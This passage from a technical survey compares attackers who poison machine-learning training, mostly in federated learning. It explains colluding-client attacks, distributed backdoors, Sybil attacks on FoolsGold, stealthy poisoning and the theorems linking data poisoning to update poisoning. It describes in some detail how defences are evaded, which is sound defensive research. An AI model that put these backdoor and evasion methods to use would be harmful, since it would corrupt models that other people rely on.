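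They then designed three attacks that took the filters into account. Poisoned examples placed close together have near neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter treats them as normal. For filters with a fixed boundary, the attack searches for the most damaging examples inside it. With the filters in place and poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data, error rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a classifier of film reviews.

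The attacker had no more access or budget than before but used a differently designed attack, and filters that had been completely successful now failed. Koh and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against basic attacks may give a false sense of security.

Their attackers knew the filters and much else, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. In further tests, the attackers were wrong about the procedure. For example, they designed the attack for one type of classifier and the defender trained another. The attacks still worked against most of the filters, but the filter that measured how well the model fitted each example now prevented much of the damage. To get past that filter, an attacker has to predict the model the defender will train, so knowing the defence is of limited use without knowing the model.

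Koh and colleagues' experiments showed that stronger regularization could make an attack more damaging, whereas Demontis and colleagues found that it made models harder to poison. The results may differ because Demontis and colleagues' attackers designed new poisoned examples for each model, while Koh and colleagues' attackers used the same examples throughout.

A test that uses only attacks older than the defence can show that the defence stops people who reuse old attacks. But an old attack may fail simply because the defence is unusual, and an attacker who learns how the defence works may need only a trivial change to get past it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), another paper on filtering the documents that language models look up, adopts a strict rule from Carlini and co-workers that such a test establishes nothing, which slightly overstates the problem.

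Designers of new defences now often test them against an attacker who knows how they work. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defence that relies on models learning backdoors quickly. A decoy part of the network learns the backdoor early in training, which keeps it out of the main part. An attacker who knows this can look for a trigger that the network learns more slowly. On CIFAR-10, such a trigger worked 99.99% of the time without the defence and never with it. This is much better evidence than a test against an unaware attacker, but the defence's designers also chose the attack, and an opponent with more time might find a better one.

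A defence that informed attackers can evade may still be worth having if staying hidden forces them to do less damage. In *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025), the server looks for poisoned updates by checking how much the model relies on each input feature. Attackers who kept that reliance nearly constant from round to round reduced accuracy by 12.3%, compared with 32.1% for attackers without this constraint.

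### Secrecy as a defence

If informed attackers are much more dangerous, an obvious defence is to withhold information from them. Suciu and colleagues consider secret features the most promising protection for linear classifiers like the malware detector, and note that security companies already rely on them.

Whether secrecy helps depends on what the defence does with a suspicious update. In the ten-client example, nine honest clients each send +0.2. If the server discards any update longer than 1, an attacker who doesn't know the limit and sends −100 has no effect, because the server averages the other nine updates and gets 0.2. An attacker who knows the limit sends −1 and brings the average down to 0.08. If the server instead shortens long updates to a length of 1, both attackers bring the average down to 0.08, so keeping the limit secret doesn't help.

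Security engineers prefer to assume that the attacker knows how the system works, which Koh and colleagues call the principle of security by design. A former employee may reveal a secret, or the attacker may work it out by experiment, and the defender may not notice. Secrecy is also hard to measure, because nobody can list everything that an outsider might guess. Blanc and Valiant have proved that hiding the training sample from the attacker makes little fundamental difference in a wide class of statistical problems.

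The malware results probably overstate the value of secret features, because the attackers in that experiment worked only with the features they had. Suciu and colleagues note that an attacker may find stand-ins for secret features or change them indirectly. A company can reasonably keep its features secret as an extra obstacle, but it should still measure how well the detector works against an attacker who knows them.

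Secrecy is also weak against an attacker who guesses cautiously. In the ten-client example, an attacker who suspects there is a limit but doesn't know its value might send −0.5. The server accepts the update, and the average falls to 0.13. That drop is more than half as large as the one the informed attacker achieved.

### Getting past an unknown defence

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of caution in regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price. The attacker in the paper knows the training data, the features and the model, but not the defence. The usual labels don't cover this attacker, who can see every parameter of an unprotected model but doesn't know how the real one is protected.

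The attacker adds examples that maximise

α · L − (1 − α) · R

where L is the model's error and R is the risk of detection. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with a smaller α more about staying hidden. R depends on the distance r between a poisoned example and the line that fits the clean data. For a single example it is proportional to (r² − σ²)², where σ is the typical distance of an honest example from that line. The risk is therefore lowest for poisoned examples that are about as far from the line as honest ones usually are.

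Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tried the attack on four data sets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. They measured each defence by how much it reduced the model's error compared with no defence. A negative figure means that the defence increased the error.

Most of the figures were negative against the stealthiest attacks (α = 0.1). Even when the attacker did not try to hide, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, and did harm above that level.

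TRIM, one of the defences, shows how this can happen. It repeatedly selects the examples that the model fits best and trains only on those, assuming that poisoned examples fit badly. When there are many poisoned examples, they pull the fitted line towards themselves and begin to fit better than the clean ones. TRIM then discards clean examples and keeps poisoned ones. In a simple artificial test, it began to miss poisoned points once they exceeded about 24% of the data, even though it had their exact number as an input.

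The attacker in these experiments doesn't know which defence is in use but knows how defences generally work. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose their measure of risk because they knew that existing defences usually reject examples with large errors. It is realistic to assume that an attacker has this general knowledge, and it means that keeping any one defence secret helps less, because defences of the same type share the same weakness.

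The attacker also had to poison a large share of the data, because each stealthy example does less damage. When the share was small, TRIM and two similar defences usually performed well. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that adding many poisoned examples can be easy where the data come from sensors, because many devices share the same design and therefore the same security flaw. The results are less informative about an attacker who can poison only 1% of the data.

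The same paper proposes a new defence, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and rejects examples that fall too far outside the resulting range. Poisoned data that conflict with the honest data make the model less certain, which widens the range and makes BayesClean less likely to reject honest examples. It also doesn't require the number of poisoned examples as an input. It did better than most of the other defences when the poisoned share exceeded 20% to 30%. However, the comparison used the same attacks as before, which were not designed to counter BayesClean. An attacker who knew about it might place poisoned examples near the edge of the accepted range, or make the model less certain so that the range widens further.

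## Can attackers coordinate, and can they act more than once?

Malicious clients that work together can outvote honest ones or divide a task among themselves. They also give the attacker a better estimate of what the other clients will send, because a single client's update doesn't show how widely the others' updates vary.

Li and colleagues assume that attackers who don't collude have different goals or strategies and do less damage. Clients can collude within a round by agreeing on what to send, or across rounds by passing on what they saw, such as the parameters at the time, to clients that the server selects later. One person who controls many clients can do both.

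### A small shift from many clients

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that colluding workers can do harm with small deviations from honest values. Early work on robust aggregation had assumed that an attacker must send extreme values. In the paper's setting, all workers' data come from the same source. The corrupted workers pool their honest results and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter. They then all send μ + zσ, with z small enough that some honest workers' values lie further from μ.

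Suppose 24 of 50 workers are corrupt and all send the same false value. If two honest workers happen to send values above it, 26 of the 50 values are at or above the false value, and it becomes the median. Baruch and colleagues' formula gives z = 1.75, which is slightly too high, because on average only one of the 26 honest workers sends a value that far out. The version in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues counts only the honest workers and gives about 1.4, which two honest workers exceed on average.

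In a test on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the workers were corrupt and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The model lost 45% of its accuracy under the trimmed mean, 66% under Krum, and 52% under Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims them. It lost only 28% under the plain mean, because averaging with the honest workers' updates diluted the shift.

Krum did worst because it adopts a single worker's update unchanged. An update that is off by one standard deviation in every parameter is about as close to the honest updates as they are to one another, and the colluders' identical copies of it are at distance zero from each other. With only 5% of the workers corrupt, Krum lost a third of its accuracy. The trimmed mean's losses are harder to explain. With a fifth of the workers corrupt, the formula allows a shift of only about half a standard deviation, so the colluders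 did not control the median. They presumably reduced accuracy by pushing many parameters the same way in round after round.

The mean is still unsafe despite its good result, because one huge value can ruin it. Baruch and colleagues point out that one colluder could send such a value while the rest send the small shift. A robust rule would discard the huge value but still be affected by the small shifts. The colluders therefore don't need to know which rule the server uses.

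### Splitting a backdoor into pieces

In earlier backdoor attacks on federated learning, every malicious client trained on the same complete trigger. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed a distributed backdoor, in which each malicious client trains on only part of the trigger. If the trigger is a pattern of four marks, each of four clients trains on images that contain a different mark. After training, the attacker puts all four marks on an image to activate the backdoor.

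The clients' updates then have less in common than if they had all learned the same pattern. This takes little coordination, because the clients only have to agree on the pieces beforehand and needn't communicate during training.

### Fake identities

If a system lets anyone join, an attacker can enrol many times under different names instead of compromising other people's devices. Security researchers call these false identities Sybils. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that a few Sybils can be enough to poison a model. In their experiment, ten honest clients trained a model to read handwritten digits, and each held the images of one digit. The Sybils held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

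| Sybils | 1s read as 7s | 1s read correctly | Accuracy on the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 96.5% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 60.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 0% | 88.8% |

Two Sybils were enough against ten honest clients because only one of the ten had any 1s in its data. The attacker has to outnumber only the clients whose data contradict the attack, and there may be very few of them.

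A hacked phone is more useful to an attacker than a fake account. Both can send an update, but the phone also holds a real user's data, which colluding attackers can use to estimate how much honest clients' updates vary. A thousand fake accounts that share one data set add a thousand updates but no new information about the honest clients.

Sybils don't necessarily coordinate either. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, a later paper by the same three researchers, classifies them by three properties. Sybils may train on identical data, train on different data, or make up their updates without any data. They may act separately, synchronise occasionally, or synchronise every round. They may also stay in the system or keep leaving and rejoining, which stops the server from linking their past behaviour to their present identity. Most of the attacks the paper reviews use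 Sybils that don't coordinate.

### FoolsGold

Krum and the trimmed mean need the number of attackers to stay below a limit, which a server can't guarantee if anyone can create accounts. Fung and colleagues designed a defence, FoolsGold, that needs no such limit. It assumes that Sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients do.

The server adds up each client's past updates and measures the angle between every pair of totals. The cosine of that angle is 1 if two clients have pushed the model in exactly the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. FoolsGold ignores the length of the updates, which an attacker can easily vary. It then sets each client's weight in four steps:

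1. Find the client's highest similarity to any other client.
2. If the other client has an even closer match elsewhere, reduce the similarity between the two. This protects an honest client that happens to resemble a Sybil.
3. Subtract the highest remaining similarity from 1, and rescale so that the largest weight is 1.
4. Push the weights towards the extremes. With the paper's settings, any weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and any weight above about 0.62 becomes 1.

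Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.3 to one of them and almost none to anyone else. Step 2 reduces the 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.3/0.95, or about 0.09. The honest client's weight is then 0.91, and each Sybil's is 0.05. Rescaling raises these weights to 1 and about 0.055. Step 4 reduces the Sybils' weights to 0. Without that step, 990 such Sybils would have a combined weight of about 55, against 10 for ten honest clients.

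Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with 990 Sybils against ten honest clients, and it stopped the attack. The attack succeeded when they removed the fourth step.

FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker. A lone malicious client's updates don't closely match any other client's, so it keeps its full weight and looks to the server like an honest client with unusual data. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence against a small, known number of attackers. They tested it alongside Multi-Krum, configured for one attacker, while five Sybils and a lone client attacked at the same time. Each defence alone let one of the attacks through, but together they stopped both.

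A defence can thus withstand a large attack and fail against a small one. Testing only with many attackers, on the assumption that fewer are easier to stop, would miss this weakness. FoolsGold resisted 990 Sybil clients that behaved alike, but this does not show that it would resist anyone who controls 990 clients, because that attacker could leave 989 of them idle.

Sybils that coordinate closely can also avoid behaving alike. Two of them can add the same random noise to their updates with opposite signs:

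v₁ = a₁ + ζ and v₂ = a₂ − ζ

The noise ζ makes the attackers' updates look different from one another but cancels when the server adds them. This attack defeated FoolsGold on handwritten digits when FoolsGold compared all the model's parameters. The attack failed when FoolsGold compared only the most influential tenth, because noise in those parameters would also have disturbed the attack. Comparing only the top hundredth made honest clients look alike too, and accuracy fell.

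Sybils can also calculate how similar their updates are to one another and send poisoned ones only while that similarity is low. In a test by Fung and colleagues, this got past FoolsGold when the similarity threshold was strict enough, but the attacker then needed at least ten Sybils for every honest client whose data opposed the attack, compared with slightly more than one without the defence. Their later paper lists coordinated attacks, including distributed backdoors, among those that FoolsGold does not handle well.

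FoolsGold is also hard to use with phones. The server needs access to individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation, and a phone that takes part only once has no history to compare. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Fifty clients require 1,225 comparisons, and 5,000 require about 12.5 million. The paper's own defence, SybilWall, adapts FoolsGold to networks without a central server.

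### How often the attacker gets a turn

Colluding within a round is possible only if the server selects at least two of the attacker's clients at once. If it selects m clients at random from a very large population, of which a fraction p are compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

For 50 clients per round, this gives:

| Clients compromised | Average number per round | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with two or more |
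|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 9% |
| 20% | 10 | over 99.99% | 99.98% |

If an attacker controls 0.01% of clients, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for update poisoning, a compromised client takes part in about five rounds out of a thousand. Two take part in the same round about once in 80,000 rounds. If the attacker controls 20% of clients, only about one round in 70,000 has no compromised clients.

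An experimenter who raises the attacker's share of clients from 0.01% to 20% therefore changes three dimensions of the attacker profile at once, because the attacker has more clients, is almost always present and can almost always collude within a round. The main tests in *A Little Is Enough* gave the attacker all three advantages, since colluders made up 20% or 24% of the workers in every round. Such an attacker is plausible if two out of ten hospitals conspire, or if an app admits unlimited fake accounts. An attacker who controls 0.01% of a large population of phones can realistically collude only across rounds.

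Larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker, but each attacker has less influence on the round. With 5,000 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, 39% of rounds include an attacker and 9% include two or more, but each attacker supplies only one of 5,000 updates.

### Fixed and changing attacks

A client that takes part only once can't revise its attack, but if it colludes with others, a later client can check the result. An attacker who takes part in 0.5% of rounds still waits 200 rounds on average between looks at the model, and honest clients will have changed it a great deal by then.

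A static attack can still affect training many times. If an attacker plants mislabelled photographs on a phone before training starts, the photographs affect the model whenever the server selects that phone, with no further action from the attacker. Participation rate and the ability to revise an attack are therefore separate dimensions.

Some dynamic attacks exploit defences that track clients' past behaviour. Li and colleagues describe an on-off attack in which a client behaves honestly until the server trusts it, then sends poisoned updates, and behaves honestly again when its reputation drops. Fung and colleagues' later paper adds an attack on the length of training, which many systems end when the model's error or its updates stop changing much. Five Sybils among fifteen clients kept the model from settling for as long as the attacker chose, then interfered less so that training would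 end without arousing suspicion. Multi-Krum prevented this when it was set to tolerate more attackers than were present, but failed when it was set to tolerate only two.

### What remains after the attacker leaves

Planted behaviour fades as honest updates change the parameters it depends on, though more slowly if the trigger is rare. An attacker who can act only a few times can also plan for this fading.

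*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls one client, has no colluders and faces a server that limits the length of updates. In the standard attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the client looks for the update that best plants the backdoor in the current model. Wen and colleagues' attacker instead uses its own data to simulate what honest clients will do over the next few rounds, and looks for the update that will leave the strongest backdoor after those rounds. The simulation partly makes up for the lack of colluders.

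Each model trained for 2,000 rounds with ten updates per round. In the image experiments, the attacker acted in 100 randomly chosen rounds among the first 500, supplying 0.5% of all updates. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data, the backdoor worked 74% of the time on average after the last attack, compared with 48% for the standard method. The rates were 31% and 11% for predicting the next word in Reddit posts, but only slightly better than the standard method for judging whether tweets are positive or negative, at 30% and 27%.

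Anticipation helped less when the attacker acted in consecutive rounds (68% with it and 64% without it on CIFAR-10), because an attacker who acts in every round can repair damage to the backdoor. Simulating more rounds ahead did not always help. The attack planted the backdoor fastest when it simulated 11 rounds, but the backdoor lasted longest when it simulated nine.

Wen and colleagues call randomly spaced turns realistic. They are more realistic than consecutive turns, but 100 turns in 500 rounds is still a lot. With ten clients per round and 0.01% of a large population compromised, an attacker would get half a turn on average in 500 rounds. The experiments show that limiting the length of updates doesn't stop a patient attacker with a few per cent of the clients, but they don't show what an attacker with far fewer could do. Wen and colleagues also report that Krum, Multi-Krum and the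 median mitigate their attack, which they designed only to get past a length limit.

Another method, Neurotoxin, changes only parameters that honest clients rarely update. Zhang and colleagues explain that this works because most of the change in an honest update falls on a small number of parameters. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, Neurotoxin made the standard backdoor last longer but was slow to plant it, and did worse overall than anticipation. However, the comparison put Neurotoxin at a disadvantage, because it normally identifies the rarely updated parameters from the previous round's honest update. An attacker who participates only occasionally doesn't see that update, so Wen and colleagues had to estimate the parameters from the attacker's own data.

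### Measuring an attack by how long it lasts

Time can also replace the number of poisoned examples as the attacker's budget. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, consider a company that keeps collecting data and retrains its model every month. Anyone who can post one poisoned example can probably post thousands, so a limit on their number may mean little. Posting something last year is impossible. Wang and Feizi therefore define two measures:

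earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

Here t_first and t_last are the dates of the first and last poisoned examples, and t_end is the date collection ends. If collection ends in December and the attacker was active in September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two months.

Temporal aggregation, a defence against poisoning, trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest 24 models. An attack that began 11 months ago can affect at most 11 votes, however many examples it involved. If all 24 models would otherwise give the correct answer, that answer still wins by at least 13 to 11. If each model instead trained on the 12 months of data up to its date, a single month of poisoning could reach 12 of the 24 models.

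Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the model had to sort into 41 categories. For a sizeable share of the headlines, they could prove that no attack begun within the previous 8 to 11 months would change the prediction. When the attack could happen at any time in the past, they could prove this only for attacks lasting no more than 6 to 9 months, because the attacker can choose the months in which poisoning does the most harm.

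The defence reduced accuracy only slightly on this task, partly because news changes fast. A model trained on the latest month was right 54.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% for one trained on the latest year. For travel headlines, however, a year of data raised accuracy from 52% to 62%, so splitting the data by month would reduce accuracy more where the subject changes slowly.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who started early enough, and leaving a poisoned web page online for two years takes little effort. The guarantee also holds only if attackers cannot backdate their examples. Someone who buys an expired domain, as Carlini and colleagues did, can replace images that a published list dates to years before the purchase. A company that took its dates from the list would treat the new images as old and misjudge the start of the attack by years.

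## Which attackers are stronger than which?

One attacker dominates another if it can do everything the other can, with at least as much knowledge and at least as large a budget. For example, someone who can replace ten training examples dominates someone who can only relabel ten, because a replacement can keep the old input and change only the label.

A strategy is any rule for choosing an attacker's next action based on everything the attacker has seen so far. Attacker A dominates attacker B if A can use every strategy that B can. Extra knowledge, such as the model's parameters, and extra clients only add strategies, because the attacker can ignore the knowledge and leave the clients idle.

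| Dimension | Dominating attacker | Dominated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to examples** | Replaces n whole examples | Changes n labels, or alters n inputs slightly |
| **Access to clients** | Sends false updates | Poisons the data on the same clients |
| **Knowledge** | Sees the current parameters in every round | Sees old parameters, or none |
| **Coordination** | Controls clients that share what they know | Controls the same clients acting separately |
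| **Timing** | Can revise the attack during training | Fixes the attack beforehand |

Each row assumes that the two attackers are equal in every other dimension. Even within one dimension, some pairs cannot be ranked. For example, an annotator who can change only labels and a contributor who can change only inputs each have options that the other lacks.

### Attackers that cannot be ranked

Dominance is therefore only a partial order, and it does not rank even the two attackers that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. One sends false updates from 0.01% of clients, and the other poisons the data on 0.1% of them. The update poisoner has more freedom on each client, but the data poisoner has ten times as many clients.

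Whether an update poisoner or a data poisoner does more damage can depend on the defence. Suppose that 10,000 clients train the one-parameter model from the earlier examples, in which honest clients send +0.2 and no real example can produce an update below −1. The update poisoner controls one client and the data poisoner controls ten. If the server takes a plain mean and the update poisoner sends −10,000, the average falls to −0.80, while the data poisoner can lower it only to 0.1988. If the server shortens every update to a length of at most 1, the update poisoner lowers the average by just 0.00012, while the data poisoner still lowers it by 0.0012, ten times as much.

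### What dominance lets a defender conclude

If A dominates B, then for any given defence

greatest damage B can do ≤ greatest damage A can do

If attacker A can do everything attacker B can, a defence that stops A also stops B. Kairouz, Avent and colleagues use this reasoning in their survey of federated learning, where they say that an effective defence against white-box update poisoning would also stop black-box attacks and data poisoning.

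The inference holds under three conditions. First, both sides of the formula must measure the same kind of damage. A defence that keeps false updates from lowering accuracy may still let poisoned examples plant a backdoor. Second, the budgets must match. A defence that resists false updates from 1% of clients may still fail against poisoned data on 5%. Third, the attacks must be the best possible, but researchers mostly test with attacks that are good but not optimal. This is why, in the StingRay experiments, an attacker who could modify only part of each image did better than one who could modify all of it.

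Dominance also ranks only attackers, not defences. The trimmed mean is far better than the plain mean against arbitrary updates, yet the plain mean did better in some of Peng and colleagues' tests with false labels. Kairouz and colleagues had earlier suggested something similar, that a rule designed only for data poisoning might outperform one designed for arbitrary updates.

### Data poisoning and update poisoning

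An attacker who controls a client's software can carry out any data attack as an update attack by loading false examples, running the normal training program on them and sending the resulting update.

A data poisoner cannot do everything an update poisoner can. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. If x is larger, a small increase in x raises the result by the same amount, and a small increase in y has no effect. Ties aside, the gradient with respect to each number is always 0 or 1, whatever data the attacker supplies. An update poisoner can still report a gradient of 7 or −1.

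This shows that a data poisoner cannot produce some updates, but it might still produce an equally bad model in another way. In 2019 Kairouz and colleagues conjectured that update poisoning is provably stronger, but said they knew of no formal result. They expected any such result to depend on the number of corrupted clients and the type of model, and the gap to depend on how many parameters the model has relative to its data.

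### A setting in which the two are equivalent

The first formal answer went against the conjecture. In 2022 Farhadkhani and colleagues studied personalised federated learning, in which each user has a model of their own and all users help to train a shared one. The system minimises

Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

Here θₙ is user n's own model, Dₙ is that user's data and ρ is the shared model. L measures how badly a user's model fits that user's data. R is a penalty for the distance between a user's model and the shared one, for example λ‖ρ − θₙ‖². Each user sends the server the gradient of this penalty, which moves the shared model towards the user's own.

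Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a user can get the shared model as close as they like to a target by training honestly on false data if and only if they can steer it to that target by sending false gradients that eventually settle at a fixed value.

A model with one parameter shows how the proof works. Let λ be 1, and let nine honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1. An attacker wants the shared model to be 5. When it is 5, each honest user sends a gradient of 2 × (5 − 1) = 8, so the attacker must send −72 to keep it there. A local model of 41 produces exactly that gradient, since 2 × (5 − 41) = −72. To get this local model, the attacker invents examples, labels them with a model whose value is 41, and trains on them honestly. The shared model ends up at the average of the ten local models, (9 × 1 + 41)/10 = 5.

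The last step relies on a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning, which means that any user who supplies enough consistent data gets the model they want. Designers would want to guarantee this to honest users, and the attacker exploits the guarantee. Linear and logistic regression both have the property.

The theorem requires that a user's data single out one set of parameters. Deep neural networks generally don't meet this condition, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes. The theorem still applies if training adjusts only the last layer. It also requires convex loss functions, which roughly means that any local low point is also the lowest point overall, and it does not cover attackers whose gradients never converge.

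It also puts no limit on the attacker's data. In linear regression with the squared penalty, a single false example is enough, but the size of its input grows in proportion to the number of users N and its label grows with N², so a basic check for outliers would catch it. If the attacker uses examples of ordinary size instead, the number needed grows with N², reaching roughly a million for a thousand users.

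The attack can be easier in practice. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest users, who held 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the classifier to read every digit as the next one up. About 2,000 invented images, placed close to the boundaries between classes, worked against the squared penalty. The false-gradient version of the attack failed when the penalty grew with distance rather than its square, which caps each user's pull at λ.

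Because of the equivalence, impossibility proofs for false updates also apply to false data. If F of N users poison their data, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest average will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between honest users. With two poisoners among ten users, this limit is a quarter of the largest disagreement.

Later writers sometimes omit the theorem's conditions. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) presents the theorem as proof that the two types of attack are equivalent, but they are equivalent only in the setting described above.

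### Equal guarantees for unequal attackers

If poisoned data is the realistic threat, a defence against arbitrary updates might seem excessive. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked what it costs. They considered n workers, of which f hold poisoned data, and proved that no method based on the workers' gradients can guarantee an error below the order of

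(f/n) · ζ²/μ

Here ζ² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ from one another, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They then showed that a version of the trimmed mean, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients, has an error of the same order even when the f dishonest workers send arbitrary values.

The update poisoner can still do everything the data poisoner can, but a defender who prepares for the stronger attacker loses at most a constant factor in the worst case. The proof covers a class of well-behaved cost functions, some of them non-convex. It is consistent with the plain mean's good results against false labels, because the data poisoner here can invent whole data sets and because constant factors still matter in practice.

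The same paper compares two data poisoners, neither of which dominates the other. One corrupts all the data of a tenth of the workers, and the other corrupts a tenth of every worker's data. The resulting errors are of order 0.1 × ζ²/μ and 0.1 × σ²/μ respectively, where σ² measures how much gradients vary within one worker's data. When workers hold very different data, ζ² is large and the attacker who takes over whole workers does more harm. Unlike a ranking by dominance, a ranking by error depends on the setting.

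### A proved gap on new data

The guarantees above mostly concern how well the model fits the honest workers' training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) proves a gap between attackers in how well the model carries over to new data.

They measured stability, which is how much the trained model's loss can change when a single honest training example changes. A less stable method can do much worse on new data than on its training data. The server in their analysis uses SMEA, which averages the n − f updates that vary least among themselves. For convex costs, poisoned data worsens stability by an amount of order f/(n − f). False updates worsen it by at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) if at least a third of the workers are malicious.

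In a worst case that Boudou and colleagues constructed, the ratio between the two resulting errors on new data is of order

(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f))

With 15 workers, this expression is 2 when five are malicious and about 3 when seven are. It grows without limit as n increases and f approaches half of n.

Their attack starts with honest workers split into two equal groups that pull the model in opposite directions. The malicious workers send a value somewhat beyond one group's, so the server discards the other group's updates and the model moves a long way. The malicious workers also watch the messages between the workers and the server, and if one honest example changes, they switch to an enormous value. The server then discards the malicious updates and the model hardly moves, so changing one example determines where the model ends up.

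A data poisoner, by contrast, is limited to gradients within the range that real examples can produce, and it must choose its data before training begins. The two attackers therefore differ in access, knowledge and timing, so the theorem does not show how much of the gap comes from access alone.

The gap is compatible with the equal guarantees that Farhadkhani and colleagues found a year earlier. Both attackers can mislead the server equally about which direction improves the fit to the training data, but the update poisoner can make the trained model far more sensitive to individual examples. Boudou and colleagues also note that when workers draw fresh examples at every step, instead of reusing a fixed training set, the two attackers do comparable harm to performance on new data as well.

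The proof applies only when at least a third of the workers are malicious, as when one hospital out of three is dishonest. In a small numerical test with 15 workers, false updates did substantially more harm even when fewer than a third were malicious. Nobody has proved whether that difference is a constant factor or grows with the number of workers.

Boudou and colleagues see a practical use for the result. Each client could commit to a data set before training and attach a zero-knowledge proof that its updates come from that data. This would reduce an update poisoner to a data poisoner. The server would still need a defence against false data.

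### Turning false gradients into false images

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, compared the two kinds of access while holding knowledge and timing equal. Both attackers saw the current parameters and could revise their attack at every step, but neither saw the honest examples used at that step. The models were neural networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

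The update poisoner computed a harmful gradient and sent it. The data poisoner computed the same gradient, then searched for images that would produce a similar one. Researchers originally developed this kind of search to reconstruct private training images from their gradients, where matching images certainly exist. There may be no images that produce the harmful gradient, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of only 3,072 numbers and a network usually has far more parameters.

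With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, false gradients making up 1% of each batch reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. When the data poisoner, also with 1% of the batch, used images that imitated the small-shift attack by Baruch and colleagues, three of four training runs collapsed. Images that imitated two cruder gradient attacks only slowed training slightly.

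The difference was much larger with Adam, a training method that rescales every step. False gradients still reduced accuracy to 10%. With false images, the best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3% when they made up 1% of the batch, and to about 62% when they made up 20%. However, reaching its best accuracy took the model 17 to 34 passes over the data instead of four.

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that data poisoning can be as severe as update poisoning but succeeds less often. Their data poisoner is unusually capable because it sees the model at every step and inserts new images in response. Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out this combination in federated learning. The experiment shows what false images can do in principle, but not that someone who poisons a data set once, before training, could ruin a network in the same way.

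### Statistical models of corruption

Statisticians have long studied a simpler situation, in which an attacker corrupts a fraction η of a sample of n points from some distribution 𝒟 and an algorithm runs once on the result. Each type of corruption has two versions, depending on whether the attacker sees the sample before corrupting it.

| Type of corruption | Sample-adaptive attacker | Sample-oblivious attacker |
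|---|---|---|
| **Additive (Huber contamination)** | Adds points until they make up a fraction η of the sample | Mixes in a distribution ℰ of its choice, giving (1 − η)𝒟 + ηℰ |
| **Subtractive** | Deletes a fraction η of the points | Removes a part of 𝒟 that has probability η |
| **Label-only (agnostic noise)** | Changes a fraction η of the labels | Changes the labelling rule on at most a fraction η of inputs |
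| **Nasty noise (strong contamination)** | Replaces a fraction η of the points | Replaces 𝒟 with any distribution within η of it |

In the last row, the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Most of these attackers have close counterparts in the security literature. Someone who plants web pages is additive, a dishonest annotator is label-only, and the substitution attacks in work on certificates are nasty noise. For the same η, nasty noise is essentially at least as strong as each of the other three types, which cannot be ranked against each other.

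Blanc and Valiant describe all of these attackers with a cost function ρ(x, y) for changing a point x into y. Its value is 0 if the point is left unchanged and infinite if the change is forbidden. The sample-adaptive attacker may make any changes for which the average of ρ over the sample is at most 1. The sample-oblivious attacker must fix its rule for changing points before the sample is drawn, and the expected value of ρ per point must be at most 1.

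For nasty noise, every change costs 1/η. If η is 0.1, each change costs 10, and the attacker can make 100 changes in a sample of 1,000 points. For label-only noise, changing a label costs 1/η and changing an input costs infinity. The framework also covers additions and deletions by using a blank symbol for a missing point. Dominance is easy to check in this framework, because an attacker whose cost function is nowhere higher than another's can make every change the other can.

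### Does seeing the sample help?

Sample-adaptive attackers are at least as strong as sample-oblivious ones, apart from small random variations in how many points each corrupts. Blanc and colleagues give a simple case in which the adaptive attacker is much stronger. An algorithm receives a large number of fair coin flips and outputs yes if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With a million flips, it outputs yes about 1% of the time. An oblivious attacker who can bias the coin a little barely changes that rate, but an adaptive attacker, who sees the flips, can always force a yes by changing at most 50 of them.

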